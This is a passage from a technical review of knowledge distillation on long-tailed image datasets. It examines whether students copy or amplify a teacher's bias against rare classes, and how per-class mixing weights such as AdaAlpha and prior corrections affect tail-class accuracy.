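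The single teacher therefore seems to have been unusually bad for its students. The problem may have been mostly prior skew, because students of the same teacher reached 71.23 per cent on their worst class when Wang and colleagues rebalanced the student's loss. They do not discuss the discrepancy, though. In another of their results, a smaller student, a ResNet-32, reached 57.23 per cent on its worst class when it learned from a fixed ResNet-56 teacher. If that teacher was the same one, it cannot be the whole reason the larger students did so badly.

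The choice of teacher also mattered on CIFAR-100-LT. Students of the single teacher had a balanced accuracy of 43.86 per cent, barely above the baseline of 43.33, while students of the ten different teachers reached 45.84. Accuracy on the worst class was zero in every case. This variation is as large as many of the effects that papers on long-tailed distillation report, and repeating only the student's training will not reveal it.

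### What later papers found for tail classes

Papers that propose a new distillation method usually compare it with plain distillation and with a student trained without a teacher. Comparing these two baselines with each other is enough to answer the question, but the results may understate what plain distillation can do, because authors have little reason to tune a baseline they hope to beat.

Zhang and colleagues ran self-distillation on three large datasets. The table groups classes by the common cut-offs of 100 and 20 training images, and each cell gives the percentage accuracy without a teacher, then with one.

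| Dataset | Head | Medium | Tail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | 72.2 → 72.6 | 63.1 → 63.8 | 57.4 → 57.4 | 61.8 → 62.2 |
| Places-LT | 45.7 → 45.7 | 27.3 → 28.1 | 8.2 → 9.0 | 30.2 → 30.7 |
| ImageNet-LT | 56.9 → 58.8 | 25.4 → 26.6 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 34.6 → 35.8 |

On ImageNet-LT, distillation improved the head classes by 1.9 points and the medium classes by 1.2. The tail classes lost 0.2 points, which is too little to mean much by itself. Places-LT is the only one of the three datasets where the tail classes gained, by 0.8 points, but Zhang and colleagues took the no-teacher figures from another paper, so a difference in training could account for the gain. On all three datasets, students were about as biased with distillation as without it.

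Kim provides more data, from students that are smaller than their teachers. The next table shows the results on TinyImageNet-LT, where Kim counts the rarest third of the classes as the tail. The rarest class keeps about 50 images at an imbalance factor of 10 and about 5 at a factor of 100. The two ResNet students and teachers are wider variants of the usual networks. VGG, MobileNet and ShuffleNet are other families of image classifiers.

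| Student (teacher) | Imbalance factor | Tail, no teacher (%) | Tail, distilled (%) | Tail, teacher (%) | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 (ResNet32×4) | 10 | 29.72 | 27.34 | 38.47 | +0.78 |
| | 20 | 21.46 | 18.11 | 28.74 | +1.10 |
| | 100 | 4.73 | 3.38 | 9.53 | +0.80 |
| VGG8 (VGG13) | 10 | 31.12 | 31.92 | 32.53 | +3.40 |
| | 20 | 22.19 | 20.60 | 21.85 | +2.49 |
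| | 100 | 6.88 | 3.99 | 6.29 | +0.99 |
| MobileNetV2 (VGG13) | 10 | 26.98 | 31.24 | 32.53 | +5.87 |
| | 20 | 17.38 | 19.53 | 21.85 | +6.36 |
| | 100 | 3.97 | 3.27 | 6.29 | +5.45 |
| ShuffleNetV1 (ResNet32×4) | 10 | 24.43 | 34.67 | 38.47 | +11.95 |
| | 20 | 16.80 | 24.12 | 28.74 | +10.96 |
| | 100 | 4.71 | 5.62 | 9.53 | +7.97 |

Overall accuracy rose in all twelve settings, but tail accuracy fell in six of them. Where tail accuracy improved, it gained fewer percentage points than accuracy on the average class. Drops in tail accuracy became more common as imbalance grew, affecting one of the four students at an imbalance factor of 10, two at a factor of 20 and three at a factor of 100.

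The choice of student mattered at least as much. With the same teacher and data, at a factor of 10, ResNet8×4 lost 2.4 points on the tail while ShuffleNetV1 gained 10.2. Without a teacher, ShuffleNetV1 had an overall accuracy of 37.1 per cent, against 44.6 for ResNet8×4, so it had more to gain from distillation on every class. For a weaker student like this, the general improvement can outweigh the harm the teacher's bias does to the tail. ResNet8×4 improved by only about a point overall, which did little to offset that harm.

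Distillation gave better tail results on Kim's other datasets. On the mild versions of ImageNet-LT, where even the rarest classes have dozens of images, tail accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points in all six settings, about as much as accuracy on the average class. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 20, ResNet8×4's tail accuracy was almost unchanged, at 36.81 per cent against 36.99 without a teacher. VGG8 gained 3.4 points on the tail, and ShuffleNetV1, this time with a different teacher, gained 8.4.

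In *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization*, Nguyen, Phan and Ta (2026) distilled a ResNet32×4 into a ResNet8×4, as Kim did. They report only overall accuracy, averaged over three runs. Because the test sets are balanced, a bias that seriously hurts accuracy on rare classes should still show up in this figure.

| Imbalance factor | CIFAR-10, no teacher → distilled (%) | CIFAR-100, no teacher → distilled (%) |
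|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 92.63 → 93.15 | 72.41 → 73.04 |
| 10 | 87.41 → 87.46 | 59.97 → 59.38 |
| 50 | 78.32 → 77.27 | 48.14 → 47.87 |
| 100 | 71.0 → 70.11 | 42.42 → 42.91 |

Distillation helped slightly on both balanced datasets. On long-tailed data it helped twice and hurt four times, and no change was much larger than one point. Other papers found clearer gains in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 50, distillation added 3.1 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, while Nguyen and colleagues found a one-point loss with different networks. The contrast with Kim's results is harder to explain, because the networks were the same. On CIFAR-100-LT, Kim's distilled ResNet8×4 gained two points overall at a factor of 20, while Nguyen and colleagues measured small losses at factors of 10 and 50. Differences in the mixing weight or the individual teachers might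 explain this.

### Does the student copy the teacher's bias or exaggerate it?

Lukasik and colleagues argue that students can amplify their teacher's errors and so do worse than if they only copied the teacher. A student that only copied would have roughly the teacher's accuracy on each class, or somewhere between that and what it could reach without a teacher.

Their main evidence comes from the ten groups of CIFAR-100-LT classes that they sorted by the teacher's accuracy on test images. In the five groups where the teacher was confidently wrong on average, the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. The two networks had the same architecture, so the student's size can't explain the gap. The sorting can't explain it either, because it should slightly favor the student in these groups. Some classes will land there partly through bad luck in the teacher's training, and a second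 network should do slightly better on those classes by chance.

Lukasik and colleagues also found that the student's log-loss (its cross-entropy with the hard labels) was higher than the teacher's in all ten groups, which they read as a loss of confidence in the correct class. The higher log-loss is weaker evidence of amplified bias, because the temperature may have caused it. In their loss, the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but not the student's, so at any temperature above 1 the student learns to be less confident about everything. This would also explain why log-loss rose even in groups where the student was more accurate than the teacher.

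The ImageNet comparison added a student trained without a teacher and focused on the 100 classes where the teacher was least accurate. In the worst of these classes, the teacher was confidently wrong about most images. On these 100 classes, the distilled student did worse than the one without a teacher, which ties the harm to the teacher's errors more directly than the CIFAR result does.

They also considered whether "regularisation samples" caused the losses. These are training images for which the teacher is less confident in the correct class than the distilled student is, and earlier work had linked them to poor distillation. The rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT had the fewest of these images, so they probably don't explain the losses there.

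Repeated distillation tests amplification more directly. On CIFAR-100-LT, Lukasik and colleagues used each distilled student as the teacher of the next, keeping the architecture the same.

| Model | All classes (%) | Ten worst classes (%) | Best tenth of classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 44.16 | 3.00 | 87.70 |
| Distilled once | 45.49 | 0.90 | 88.10 |
| Distilled twice | 45.22 | 0.00 | 88.40 |
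| Distilled three times | 44.80 | 0.00 | 87.60 |

Accuracy on the worst classes fell from near 3 per cent to 0.90 per cent in the first round and to zero in the second, while most of the gain in average accuracy remained. If students merely copied their teachers, accuracy on these classes would have stayed near 3 per cent. The third round could not show a further decline because accuracy was already zero. The whole decline amounts to only about 30 test images out of 1,000, because accuracy on these classes was so low at the start.

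Kim's results are stronger evidence of the same thing, though Kim does not use them this way. In all six TinyImageNet-LT settings where distillation raised tail accuracy, the student finished between its own no-teacher accuracy and the teacher's, as copying would predict. In the six where it fell, the student finished below both. The clearest example is VGG8 at a factor of 100, where the teacher scored 6.29 per cent on the tail, the student alone scored 6.88, and the distilled student scored 3.99. With ResNet8×4, the teacher was far better on the tail than the student alone, but distillation still lowered the student's tail accuracy.

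Neither paper establishes why this happens. One possibility is that a small student cannot match all of the teacher's outputs, so it loses accuracy on the classes that affect the training loss least. Most training images belong to head classes, so matching the teacher's probabilities on those images reduces the loss far more than matching them on a few tail images. Training on hard labels has the same imbalance, but the student has less to match on each head-class image because the target contains no information about the wrong classes. Varying the student's size while keeping the teacher fixed would test this idea, and Lukasik and colleagues did something close to this on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-34 student lost 2.05 points on its ten worst classes, but a ResNet-18 student lost only 1.00. This does not fit the explanation well, since the smaller student should lose more.

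Distillation does not always exaggerate the teacher's bias, either. On CIFAR-10-LT, self-distilled students had higher worst-class accuracy than their teachers in Lukasik and colleagues' experiment and in the ten-teacher version of Wang and colleagues' experiment. Kim's VGG8 student also beat its teacher on the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 20, with 37.29 per cent accuracy against 36.43. In these cases the rarest classes had at least 25 images. Students fell below both their teachers and their own baselines mostly when the rarest classes had about five images, although Kim's ResNet8×4 did so on TinyImageNet-LT even with 50.

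## How much should the student trust the teacher against the hard labels?

On a rare class, there are good reasons to set the mixing weight $\alpha$ either high or low. The hard labels are correct, but there may be only five of them, and the label "fox" doesn't indicate whether the animal looks more like a dog or a lynx. The soft targets encode those similarities and vary less from one image to the next, but they may be wrong because the teacher learned the class from the same five images.

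In image classification, the labels at least provide a check on the teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that in language-model distillation, the teacher usually generates the hard labels too, so this check is missing.

### What soft targets add when labels are scarce

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, argue that soft targets help because they reduce variance. Suppose a kind of blurred picture shows a fox 70 per cent of the time and a dog 30 per cent of the time. The student should learn these true probabilities, $p^*$. Each hard label is a single draw from them, either fox or dog, and five draws can easily split 5 to 0 or 2 to 3. A teacher that predicted $p^*$ exactly would supply 0.7 and 0.3 every time. Menon and colleagues prove that, for any given student, the loss computed with $p^*$ has the same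 expected value as the loss computed with hard labels and never a higher variance. The variances are equal only if the student's loss is the same for every label an image could have, as it is when each image has only one possible label.

They checked this on synthetic data with two overlapping classes, where they could calculate $p^*$ exactly. A linear classifier trained on $p^*$ was clearly more accurate than one trained on hard labels when there were few training examples, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. This is encouraging for tail classes, which have few training examples.

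A real teacher only estimates $p^*$. For this case, Menon and colleagues prove a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p^\top \ell\,\big] \;+\; c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - p^*\rVert\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the student's expected loss on new data, and $\tilde R$ is its loss on $N$ training examples with the teacher's probabilities $p$ as targets. The vector $\ell$ lists the student's loss for each possible label, and $c$ is a constant. The variance term comes from random sampling of the training examples and shrinks as $N$ grows. The other term measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and adding training examples for the student does not reduce it.

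*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), the paper's first version, concludes from this that distillation should help a student with plenty of unlabelled images if the teacher's error is smaller than the error the student would make learning from its limited labels.

For the blurred pictures, the proportion of foxes among $n$ labels has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 / n$, which is 0.042 with five labels and 0.00042 with 500. A teacher that gives fox a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.04, which is slightly smaller than the variance with five labels but almost a hundred times larger than the variance with 500. A rare class can therefore benefit from a teacher that is too inaccurate to help with a common one, although the teacher is usually less accurate on rare classes.

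The bound assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate samples, but they do not in the long-tailed experiments described so far. If the teacher has memorised the student's training images, its soft targets are close to the hard labels and most of the reduction in variance disappears. Menon and colleagues also warn that the bound may be loose and that it does not establish when distillation must fail.

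Their experiments do support the idea that a teacher's accuracy matters less than how good its probabilities are. Among artificial teachers with identical accuracy, those with more distorted probabilities produced less accurate students. On balanced CIFAR-100, teachers became more accurate as they deepened from 8 to 56 layers, but an 8-layer student did best with the 14-layer teacher, which had the best probabilities on test images. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the student's training dynamics. Teachers whose probabilities were closer to $p^*$ made training less noisy and students more accurate.

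Most of this theory describes the student that minimises the loss and ignores the training steps that lead to it, as *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) notes, but those steps may matter. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found that students do not simply end up with their teacher's probabilities. In all their image experiments, when the teacher had low confidence in its answer, the student often had even less, on training images or on test images, even when the two networks had the same architecture. They link this to gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, which distillation exaggerates. They argue that this generally helps accuracy. It might hurt rare classes, however, because a pattern that appears in only five images is likely to be among the weakest. Their experiments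 used standard benchmarks, so the effect on rare classes remains a guess.

### Why one weight cannot suit every class

The same blurred pictures show how the best mixing weight depends on the class. Suppose the student learns a mixture of the label average, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the teacher's probability, with weight $\alpha$. If the label average has variance $v$ and the teacher is off by a fixed amount $b$, the expected squared error of the mixture is $(1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 b^2$, which is smallest at

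$$\alpha = \frac{v}{v + b^2}$$

| Class | Labels | Teacher's probability for fox (truth 0.70) | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Rare | 5 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Rare | 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rare | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A global weight of 0.14 would make too little use of a good teacher on the rare class, while a weight of 0.94 would be disastrous with the teacher in the last row. Scarce labels are a reason to rely on the teacher, so a rare class should get a low weight only if the teacher's error is large enough to outweigh that scarcity. Real training is more complicated than this formula, partly because the teacher usually learned from the same labels and so repeats their chance quirks.

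*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proposes a related rule for language models, which weights the teacher by comparing its predictive variance with the student's. But variance measures only how much a model's answers scatter, so a teacher that labels every fox a dog would have low variance and get a high weight.

A review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, treats the teacher's predictions as a Bayesian prior and the hard labels as data. In their version of the loss, the hard loss has weight 1 and the soft loss has weight $\lambda$, so each soft target counts like $\lambda$ extra observations, divided among the classes according to the teacher's probabilities. Every image brings its own soft target, so the teacher's share of the total weight stays at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ whether a class has five images or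 500, whereas in most Bayesian analyses the data eventually outweigh the prior. Fang and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ "should ideally not be a global constant" and should rise where the teacher is reliable, but it is difficult to find out where that is.

### Weights from the losses on each image

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021) set a weight for each training image in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*. Like Menon and colleagues, they divide the student's error into bias and variance, but they measure bias from the hard label instead of from $p^*$, so even a perfect teacher adds bias whenever its soft targets differ from the labels. They assume distillation lowers the variance, citing earlier evidence that distilled students are better calibrated and more consistent.

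On the regularisation samples mentioned earlier, where the teacher is less confident than the student, the soft target's effect outweighs the hard label's. Students did worse when there were more of these images, so removing the soft loss from them seemed an obvious improvement. On balanced CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy from 74.92 to 74.59 per cent. Using the soft loss only on these images gave 73.86 per cent, which was still better than the 73.26 per cent of a student without a teacher. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the soft loss on every image and multiplied it by

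$$w = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{CE}(y, q)}{\mathrm{CE}(y, p)}\right)$$

The exponent compares the student's hard loss with the teacher's, both at temperature 1.

| Teacher's probability for the correct class | Student's probability | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

With these weights, accuracy rose to 75.78 per cent. But Zhou and colleagues tested them only on balanced CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the formula has two weaknesses on rare classes. It depends on the ratio of the losses, so a teacher that is very wrong still gets a weight of 0.63 if the student is equally wrong. It also uses the teacher's loss on training images, which the teacher may have memorised. A teacher that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a memorised fox image gets almost full weight, even if it does badly on new foxes.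 Lukasik and colleagues found that the rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have the fewest regularisation samples, so the formula would seldom reduce the teacher's influence there.

Nguyen and colleagues call a fixed mixing weight "brittle" on imbalanced data. Their 2026 comparison includes Zhou's weights. The table shows the change in overall accuracy relative to ordinary distillation, in percentage points.

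| Imbalance factor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | +0.76 | +2.14 |
| 10 | +0.04 | +2.18 |
| 50 | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| 100 | −1.58 | −0.65 |

The weights helped on balanced and mildly imbalanced data but hurt at the two higher imbalance factors. Memorised tail images could explain the reversal, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

### AdaAlpha sets a weight for each class

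Lukasik and colleagues avoid memorised images by measuring the teacher on images held out of its training. Their method, AdaAlpha, gives each class $y$ its own mixing weight:

$$\alpha_y = \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,p_y - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\Big]\Big)$$

The average runs over held-out images of class $y$, and $L$ is the number of classes. The expression in brackets is a margin, the probability of the correct class minus the average probability of the others. Since the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, the margin depends on the correct class alone. Writing $\bar p$ for the teacher's mean probability for the correct class gives

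$$\alpha_y = \bar p - \frac{1-\bar p}{L-1} = \frac{L\,\bar p - 1}{L-1}$$

or zero if this is negative. The weight therefore reaches zero only when $\bar p$ falls to $1/L$, the probability that a uniform guess would give.

| Teacher's mean probability $\bar p$ | $\alpha_y$ with 2 classes | $\alpha_y$ with 10 classes | $\alpha_y$ with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
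| 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With 100 classes, $\alpha_y$ is never more than about 0.01 below $\bar p$, so AdaAlpha in effect uses the teacher's average confidence in the correct class as the mixing weight. Lukasik and colleagues' claim that the method completely ignores a teacher that is incorrect on average holds only with two classes. With 100 classes, a teacher that gives held-out foxes a probability of 0.70 for dog and 0.10 for fox still gets a weight of 0.09. The margin they used to diagnose confident errors, which subtracts the highest probability among the wrong classes from that of the correct class, would be −0.60 for the same teacher.

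This mildness may not matter much, because a weight of 0.5 or less always leaves the correct label with the highest combined target.

A more serious problem is that $\bar p$ measures the teacher's confidence, which is low when the teacher has learned a class poorly but also when a good teacher sees an ambiguous class. If two equally common species can't be told apart in photographs, a perfect teacher gives each one a probability of 0.5, and AdaAlpha cuts the teacher's weight to about a half. According to Menon and colleagues, soft targets reduce variance the most in such cases. The formula also leaves out the number of labels, so the teacher gets the same weight on two classes with the same $\bar p$, even if one has 500 training images and the other has five.

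### What AdaAlpha achieved

Lukasik and colleagues tested AdaAlpha and a related method, AdaMargin, by self-distillation. All figures are percentages, and "overall" is the accuracy over all classes.

| Dataset | Measure | No teacher | Distilled | AdaAlpha | AdaMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Overall | 75.97 | 77.89 | 78.02 | 78.86 |
| | Worst class | 60.33 | 64.73 | 64.70 | 65.53 |
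| CIFAR-100-LT | Overall | 43.22 | 45.39 | 48.57 | diverged |
| | Ten worst classes | 2.33 | 0.87 | 4.20 | diverged |
| ImageNet-LT | Overall | 45.41 | 45.98 | 46.15 | diverged |
| | 100 worst classes | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.08 | diverged |

AdaAlpha did best on CIFAR-100-LT, where it raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points over ordinary distillation. On the ten worst classes, correct answers rose from about 9 to 42 out of 1,000. AdaAlpha made almost no difference to the worst class of CIFAR-10-LT, where ordinary distillation had already helped. On balanced ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 23.64 per cent without a teacher. Ordinary distillation lowered it to 22.02 per cent, and AdaAlpha brought it back up to 23.22 per cent.

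The lack of any gain on the worst classes of ImageNet-LT is unsurprising, because reducing the teacher's weight can undo harm done by the teacher but cannot add information missing from both the teacher and the labels. If the teacher has learned almost nothing about a class, its weight falls close to zero and the student learns from the hard labels. Training on those labels without a teacher gave only 1.39 per cent accuracy on the 100 worst classes. Lukasik and colleagues' baseline on ImageNet also used an $\alpha$ of only 0.2, so the teacher already had little influence.

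On CIFAR-100-LT, AdaAlpha did better than the labels alone, possibly because unequal weights change the class totals. Suppose the teacher gives fox a probability of 0.002 on each of 500 dog images and 0.8 on each of five fox images. The fox total is then 5 with either the hard labels or the teacher's soft targets. If AdaAlpha gives the teacher a weight of 0.9 on dog images and 0.1 on fox images, the total rises to 5.8. The dog images contribute 0.9 because they keep most of the teacher's small fox probabilities, and the fox images contribute 4.9 because their targets stay close to the hard labels. The student learns to predict fox somewhat more often, even if the teacher's soft targets are no more accurate.

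The comparison on the CIFAR datasets also has a weak baseline. The ordinary distilled students were trained without hard labels, so AdaAlpha both added the labels and varied their weight by class. A single weight for all classes, tuned on the held-out images, might have produced part of the gain, but Lukasik and colleagues don't report testing this.

Their ablations partly fill this gap, but they used balanced CIFAR-100. The ± figures give the reported spread.

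| Method | Overall (%) | Ten worst classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAlpha | 75.52 ± 0.10 | 56.59 ± 0.44 |
| No soft loss on the hardest 10% of classes | 75.40 ± 0.04 | 55.79 ± 1.19 |
| AdaAlpha's weights, shuffled among the classes | 74.56 ± 0.93 | 53.10 ± 1.22 |
| Zhou's weights | 75.14 ± 0.29 | 53.89 ± 0.66 |

Shuffling keeps the average weight the same but changes which class gets which weight. It lowered the score on the ten worst classes by 3.5 points, so on this dataset it matters which classes get the low weights. Finer differences between the weights matter less. Removing the teacher from the hardest tenth of classes came within 0.8 points of AdaAlpha, a gap smaller than the spread of AdaAlpha's results. Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ignoring the teacher on whole classes is not enough.

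On iNaturalist 2018, reported accuracy on the 20 worst classes also rose from 5.00 per cent with ordinary distillation to 13.33 per cent with AdaAlpha. These figures are unlikely to cover all 8,142 species. The test set has three images per species, so with overall accuracy near 53 per cent, far more than 20 species should have no correct answers, and accuracy on the worst 20 should be zero. Every overall figure in that table is a multiple of a third of a per cent, as it would be for 100 species and 300 images. If the test used 100 species, the gain on the worst classes is from three correct images to eight, out of 60.

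### Can two held-out images determine a weight?

To estimate the weights on CIFAR-100-LT, Lukasik and colleagues held out 20 images per class, or half the images of any class with 40 or fewer. About 45 of the 100 classes have 40 or fewer images. A class with five images contributes only two or three to the estimate, and the estimate reflects a teacher trained on only the other two or three images of that class.

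An estimate from two held-out examples can be almost meaningless. Suppose the teacher recognises 30 per cent of new foxes, giving the fox class a probability of 0.90 for those and 0.02 for the rest. Its true mean probability is 0.284, and with 100 classes AdaAlpha should set the weight at 0.28. With two held-out foxes, the estimated mean can only be 0.02, 0.46 or 0.90.

| Held-out foxes recognised | Chance | Estimated $\alpha_y$ |
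|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.90 |

None of them is close to 0.28. With 20 held-out images, the standard error of the mean probability would be about 0.09, which is small enough to be useful. The weights are thus least reliable for the classes that AdaAlpha is meant to protect. A weight that is too low, such as 0.01, leaves the student with its hard labels, while one that is too high, such as 0.90, could make it learn the teacher's errors almost in full.

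AdaMargin is far more sensitive to these errors because it divides by the weights. Its loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \neq y} \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_y}\, e^{z_j - z_y}\Big]$$

where $z$ stands for the student's scores. If the weights are 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the dog term on a fox picture counts eight times as much as usual. This is equivalent to adding $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ to the dog score during training, so the student must learn to score fox higher to compensate. With 100 classes and a mean probability of 0.02 for fox, the multiplier is about 79. At 0.011 it is about 790, and at 0.01 or below the formula requires division by zero.

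Training diverged on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, where some classes have only about five images. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to weights estimated from a couple of examples. At least one run on CIFAR-100-LT must have produced a usable student, since their appendix plots its results by class. On CIFAR-10-LT, where every class had at least 20 held-out images, AdaMargin was the best method in the table.

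Cross-fitting, which Menon and colleagues mention as a way for teacher and student to share a training set, would make better use of the few images available. Each of several teachers trains on most of the data and is tested on the rest, so all five fox images contribute to the estimate. In the example above, this would reduce the standard error from 0.29 to 0.18, though it requires training several teachers instead of one. Pooling estimates across classes of similar size would reduce the error further, but would also hide the differences between rare classes that the weights should reflect. Later methods learn the weights with a small network, or use a gate that drops the teacher on rare-class samples.

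## Which teacher errors can reweighting correct in principle?

Multiplying a teacher's probabilities by one number per class removes some of its errors exactly but leaves others. Wang and colleagues worked out much of the theory alongside experiments, starting from what an ideal classifier would predict under different goals.

### One multiplier per class

Let $p^*_y(x)$ be the true probability of class $y$ for image $x$, in data with the same class proportions as the training set, and let $\pi_y$ be the class prior. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over images. Balanced training minimises the average over classes. Worst-class training minimises the loss of whichever class currently has the highest. For cross-entropy, unlimited data and a model that can take any form, Theorem 1 gives the probabilities that each goal leads to:

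$$\text{ordinary: } q_y \propto p^*_y \qquad \text{balanced: } q_y \propto \frac{p^*_y}{\pi_y} \qquad \text{worst-class: } q_y \propto \frac{\lambda_y\, p^*_y}{\pi_y}$$

The weights $\lambda_y$ are fixed, one per class, and are larger for the classes with the highest loss. All three classifiers use the same information about the image and differ only in a multiplier for each class. A student with a good estimate of $p^*$ could therefore reach any of the three goals by changing only these multipliers.

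In distillation, the student gets the teacher's probabilities instead of $p^*$. Suppose two classes, head and tail, have priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and an image's true tail probability is 0.3. If the teacher also gives 0.3, dividing each class's probability by its prior turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.78 and 3, and the tail's share becomes $3/3.78 \approx 0.79$. The table adds two images on which the teacher gives the tail class only 0.02.

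| Image | True tail probability | Teacher's tail probability | Teacher's, divided by the priors | Ideal balanced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The correction works for A and C but fails for B. The teacher's output is identical for images B and C, so no class weight can separate them.

Class weights can correct a teacher exactly when, for each pair of classes, its odds are wrong by the same factor on every image. Prior skew meets this condition, but missing knowledge generally doesn't. On image B, the true odds of tail to head are 0.43 and the teacher's are 0.02, so the teacher understates them by a factor of 21. If it did so on every image, a tail multiplier of $9 \times 21 = 189$ would restore all the ideal values.

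The training class sizes give only the 9 in that product, not the 21. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the prior that a model has in effect learned, by averaging the model's probability for each class over data with the test set's class proportions, and then divides by that estimate. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points for all twelve existing long-tailed models in its ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 tables.

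Prior correction also assumes that a class's training images resemble its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for tail classes, whose few training images may not cover the variety in the test set.

### How much does the teacher's error matter?

Theorem 2 covers a student trained for worst-class performance on soft targets alone. During training, the student can only measure its loss with the teacher's probabilities on a finite sample. Call that measured loss $\hat L$, and the true worst-class loss $L$. Wang and colleagues prove that

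$$|\hat L - L| \;\le\; B \max_y\, \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{p_y(x)}{\pi^t_y} - \frac{p^*_y(x)}{\pi_y}\right| \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

where $B$ is the largest loss possible on one image and $\pi^t_y$ is the teacher's average probability for class $y$. They divide by this average instead of the true prior because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's class totals, so the two can differ.

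The first term measures the teacher's error after this normalisation. It cannot exceed $2B$, because both ratios average to 1. In a small example with the same priors, a third of the images are ambiguous, with a true tail probability of 0.3, and the rest are clear images that certainly belong to the head class. The next table compares three teachers that all assign the tail class zero probability on the clear images. The student has unlimited data and learns each teacher's probabilities divided by that teacher's own averages.

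| Teacher's tail probability on ambiguous images | Teacher-error term, as a multiple of $B$ | Student's tail probability on them | Student's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 on all | 0 | 0.79 | 87% |
| 0.02 on all | 0.14 | 0.75 | 87% |
| 0.30 on half, 0 on half | 1.00 | 0.89 on half, 0 on half | 69% |

All three teachers always predict "head", so they have zero accuracy on the tail class and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The first two can still produce a student as good as the data allow, because their small tail probabilities identify the right images. The third teacher assigns a tail probability of zero to half of the ambiguous images, just as it does to clear head images, so multiplying by a weight cannot separate the two.

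A teacher can therefore be useless as a classifier of rare classes and still teach them well, if its probabilities are right for each image. Calibration in the usual sense does not guarantee this. A teacher that gave the tail class a probability of 0.1 on every image would be perfectly calibrated, because one image in ten belongs to that class. But dividing by the priors would give 0.5 for every image, which would teach the student nothing.

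The sampling error depends on the class with the noisiest estimate, which will often be a rare one. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4, a further guarantee for the finished student, requires a validation set of at least $8Z\log(2m/\delta)$ images, where $m$ is the number of classes, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $Z$ is at least one divided by the teacher's smallest class average. If those averages match the class priors of CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, and $\delta$ is 5 per cent, this comes to about 144,000 images in the same long-tailed proportions, compared with 10,847 in the training set. The theorem is more useful for its implication that, even with unlimited data, the student may fall short of the best possible one by an amount that depends on the teacher's error.

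### The student as a rescaled teacher

To train for worst-class performance, Wang and colleagues repeatedly measure the student's loss on each class with held-out images, raise the weights of the classes with high losses and train the student further. Proposition 3 describes the result in self-distillation, where the student can reproduce the teacher exactly. On every training image, the student's probabilities are

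$$q_y(x) \propto w_y\, p_y(x)$$

with one number $w_y$ per class, built up from the weights used along the way. However elaborate the procedure, the student ends up as the teacher with its classes rescaled.

The held-out images can have either soft targets from the teacher or hard labels. With hard labels, the guarantee depends less on the teacher's errors, but accurate estimates require more images. The hard labels also only help to choose the weights $w_y$, so the student still learns from the teacher's targets for each training image.

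The proposition covers only training images, which the teacher has often memorised. If the teacher assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 0.998 for dog and 0.002 for fox, and the loss weights fox 100 times as heavily as dog, the student's target for fox becomes 0.17. The student learns something about foxes from this picture if the 0.002 reflected a real resemblance, but if the 0.002 was noise, the weight magnifies it a hundredfold.

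### Do class weights last in a network that fits every example?

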